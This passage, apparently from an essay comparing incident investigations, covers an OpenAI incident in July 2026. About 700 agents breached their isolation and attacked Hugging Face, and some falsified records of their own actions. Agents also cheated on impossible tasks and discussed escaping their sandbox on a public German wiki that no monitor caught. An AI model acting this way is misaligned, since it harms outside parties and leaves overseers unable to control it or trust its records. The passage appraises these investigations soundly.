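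AWS's account has gone undisputed partly because nobody outside the company has been in a position to show that it is wrong. AWS commits to publishing a summary after every major outage and keeping it online for at least five years, but a summary doesn't let outsiders check the logs or the code. In 2010, several groups had both an interest in a different answer and some data to support one. I still find AWS's account convincing because it is specific and admits a fault in the company's own software.

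### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents communicated with one another during a test in which they were supposed to be isolated, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI invited three outside researchers from the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research to study the agents' behavior. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their findings and methods. OpenAI published its own 37-page account on the same day (Fortune, *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*, 2026).

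The researchers spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and had more evidence each time. They relied mainly on a copy of the agents' message board, which held over 70,000 messages and files, and on transcripts of individual agents' actions and written reasoning.

| Visit | Transcripts | Messages traced to the agent that wrote them |
|---|---|---|
| July 29–31 | About 80, then 285 | No check |
| August 5–6 | About 285 | 3 of 15 about the attack |
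| August 15–16 | About 1,300 | 99 of 100 on any subject |

The last column shows how well the transcripts covered the agents' activity. The researchers drew 100 messages at random and had AI agents search the transcripts for each one's writer. On the second visit, 15 of the 100 messages concerned the attack, and the search found the writers of only three. OpenAI later found six of the 15, and coverage was roughly 30% in a larger check. An explanation written in early August would therefore have missed most of the relevant activity. It would also have relied on transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. The researchers described these limits in their draft, and OpenAI then supplied a far more complete set.

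On the third visit, the search found the exact action behind 93 of 100 messages and the likely writer of another six. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents in their data produced well over 95% of the board's activity. A sample of 100 is slightly too small to establish that by itself, since 99 matches out of 100 are consistent with a true figure as low as 94.6%. Wijk and colleagues estimate that the transcripts capture only a little over 90% of the activity, because many have gaps. The check covers only the main board, and the agents had other ways to communicate.

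The researchers traced messages on the board in both directions, producing something close to a provenance graph. For the most important messages, an AI model identified who had written and read them, and rated from 1 to 5 how much each had changed what the reader did next. The ratings were meant to separate having access to a message from using it, but they rely on a model's judgment rather than an experiment. The researchers also traced assignments from agent to agent. Of 30 randomly chosen agents, nine had received work that originated with one coordinating agent. Because the sample is small, the true share could be from about 15% to 49%.

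To work out who influenced whom, investigators also need the order of events, but the transcripts had no times for individual actions. The researchers looked for moments when an agent happened to see the current time and estimated the other times from those. When they hid known times and estimated them, the median error was 12 seconds and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes. But most of the known times were close together, which made the test easy. The worst error was about nine hours, long enough to make an effect appear to come before its cause.

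The record was not fully reliable. In at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, an agent had falsified parts of the record of its own actions. The researchers learned of this only on the third visit. The falsifications they found were small tests and easy to spot, but better ones would be harder to find.

### AI analysts as explainers

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, far more than three people could read in six days. The researchers gave most of the analysis to agents based on OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol, using roughly $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI. The agents searched all the transcripts for 12 kinds of behavior and wrote well over a thousand pages. The researchers checked what they could but had to rely on the agents for much of the rest.

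Some of the errors went unnoticed for a while. One analyst left a large amount of data out of a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Results also depended on the definitions used. At least 20% of the agents showed interest in tampering with their transcripts under a narrow definition, while earlier estimates with looser definitions were around 50%.

An analyst's bias is harder to correct than its errors. The researchers found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had described something malicious in a misleading way, and the analyst's write-up did not make clear that the description was deceptive. A second analyst based on the same model reviewed the case and suggested that the first might have overstated the problem.

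This is more worrying because the analyst, GPT-5.6 Sol, was the same model as about 5% of the agents in the attack. Wijk and colleagues noticed no lies in its analysis but are not confident that they would have caught one. Asking a second copy of the same model is a poor check, since models tend to repeat each other's mistakes. Using a model from another company would have been a better check, as would planting a few events with known explanations among the transcripts to see how many the analysts got right.

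The findings therefore vary in reliability. People can verify that a particular message exists, and the coverage test is easy to repeat. The account of the agents' motives is much less certain. The analysts tagged the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, and 97 of the agents appeared to want information about how the test would be scored. The researchers had no time to inspect these tags closely, and an agent's written reasoning may not reflect what led it to act.

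The researchers could not answer some questions without new runs. About 95% of the agents in the attack were instances of an unreleased model that OpenAI had shut down and restricted after the incident, so the researchers could not use it. They think the test contributed to the behavior, because an estimated 30% to 40% of its tasks were impossible to complete in the permitted way and this led agents to look for ways to cheat. That is plausible, but checking it directly would require running the same agents on solvable tasks only. The researchers also could not explain why a large fraction of the agents stopped at the same moment early on July 12, which did much to end the attack.

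### What the public wiki added

OpenAI had limited the investigation to seven agreed questions and the period from June 26 to July 13. The scope excluded whether the incident was part of a broader pattern and how the behavior arose in training. The report did mention that agents had been using unapproved message boards since May.

On September 4, four other researchers published a detailed account of OpenAI agents posting on DseWiki, a largely dormant German programming site. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, identifies the researchers as Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen. tbreak dates the agents' first successful edit to May 24. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports more than 15,000 edits, while Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox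 on public wiki* (2026) counts 18,000 messages under 3,700 names.

The researchers did not need OpenAI's permission to investigate. They found the activity by searching the internet (The Next Web, *No monitoring system caught the German wiki*) and rebuilt deleted pages from the site's public edit history (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki*, 2026). They also inferred that OpenAI had known about the activity, because the posts stopped abruptly after visits from addresses linked to the company. OpenAI later acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode, but did not say when it had learned of it.

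The discovery doesn't change the timeline of the July attack, but it changes what investigators need to explain. Wijk and colleagues trace how agents with impossible tasks came across one another through a particular piece of shared software. Agents in an earlier test had also met and shared ways to cheat, but they used a different site, the wiki. The details of the July attack may therefore explain how the behavior arose that time, but not why these agents tend toward it. The public posts can't settle that question either. Even the agents' task in the earlier test is unclear from outside, because Willison describes it as web research, while Ars Technica says it probably measured hacking ability.

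### Records, reruns and access

| Event | Records | Ability to rerun | Who controlled access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flash Crash | Every E-mini trade, but no canceled orders in the main study | None, because traders' rules were private | The CFTC |
| AWS outage | Logs from three systems and the source code | A formal model of the faulty part | AWS |
| OpenAI incident, July | A little over 90% of activity on the main board, with some falsified entries | None for the main model | OpenAI |
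| Public wiki | Posts and edit history, without the agents' reasoning | None | Nobody, since the history was public |

The July investigators had the most complete records but not the most complete explanation. They could read the agents' written reasoning, which nobody had for the traders of 2010, but they could not test some of their causal questions. The AWS engineers had no comparable reasoning to read, but they had the rules themselves and could check what would happen if they changed them. Keeping a restricted copy of the model for supervised experiments might have allowed similar tests in July, though OpenAI had an obvious safety reason to lock the model away.

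In the first three cases, an organization with a stake in the answer decided what others could see. Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher quoted by Nolan, thinks OpenAI's terms made a truly independent investigation impossible. In practice, OpenAI loosened those terms by inviting the researchers back twice and giving them much more data. But it could redact the report, and Wijk and colleagues say that worries about discouraging companies from allowing future investigations affected some of their judgment calls in drafting and editing, though they stand by their conclusions. They also had only one transcript for the days between June 26 and July 6, and relied on OpenAI's word that nothing important was missing from that period and that the transcripts were unredacted.
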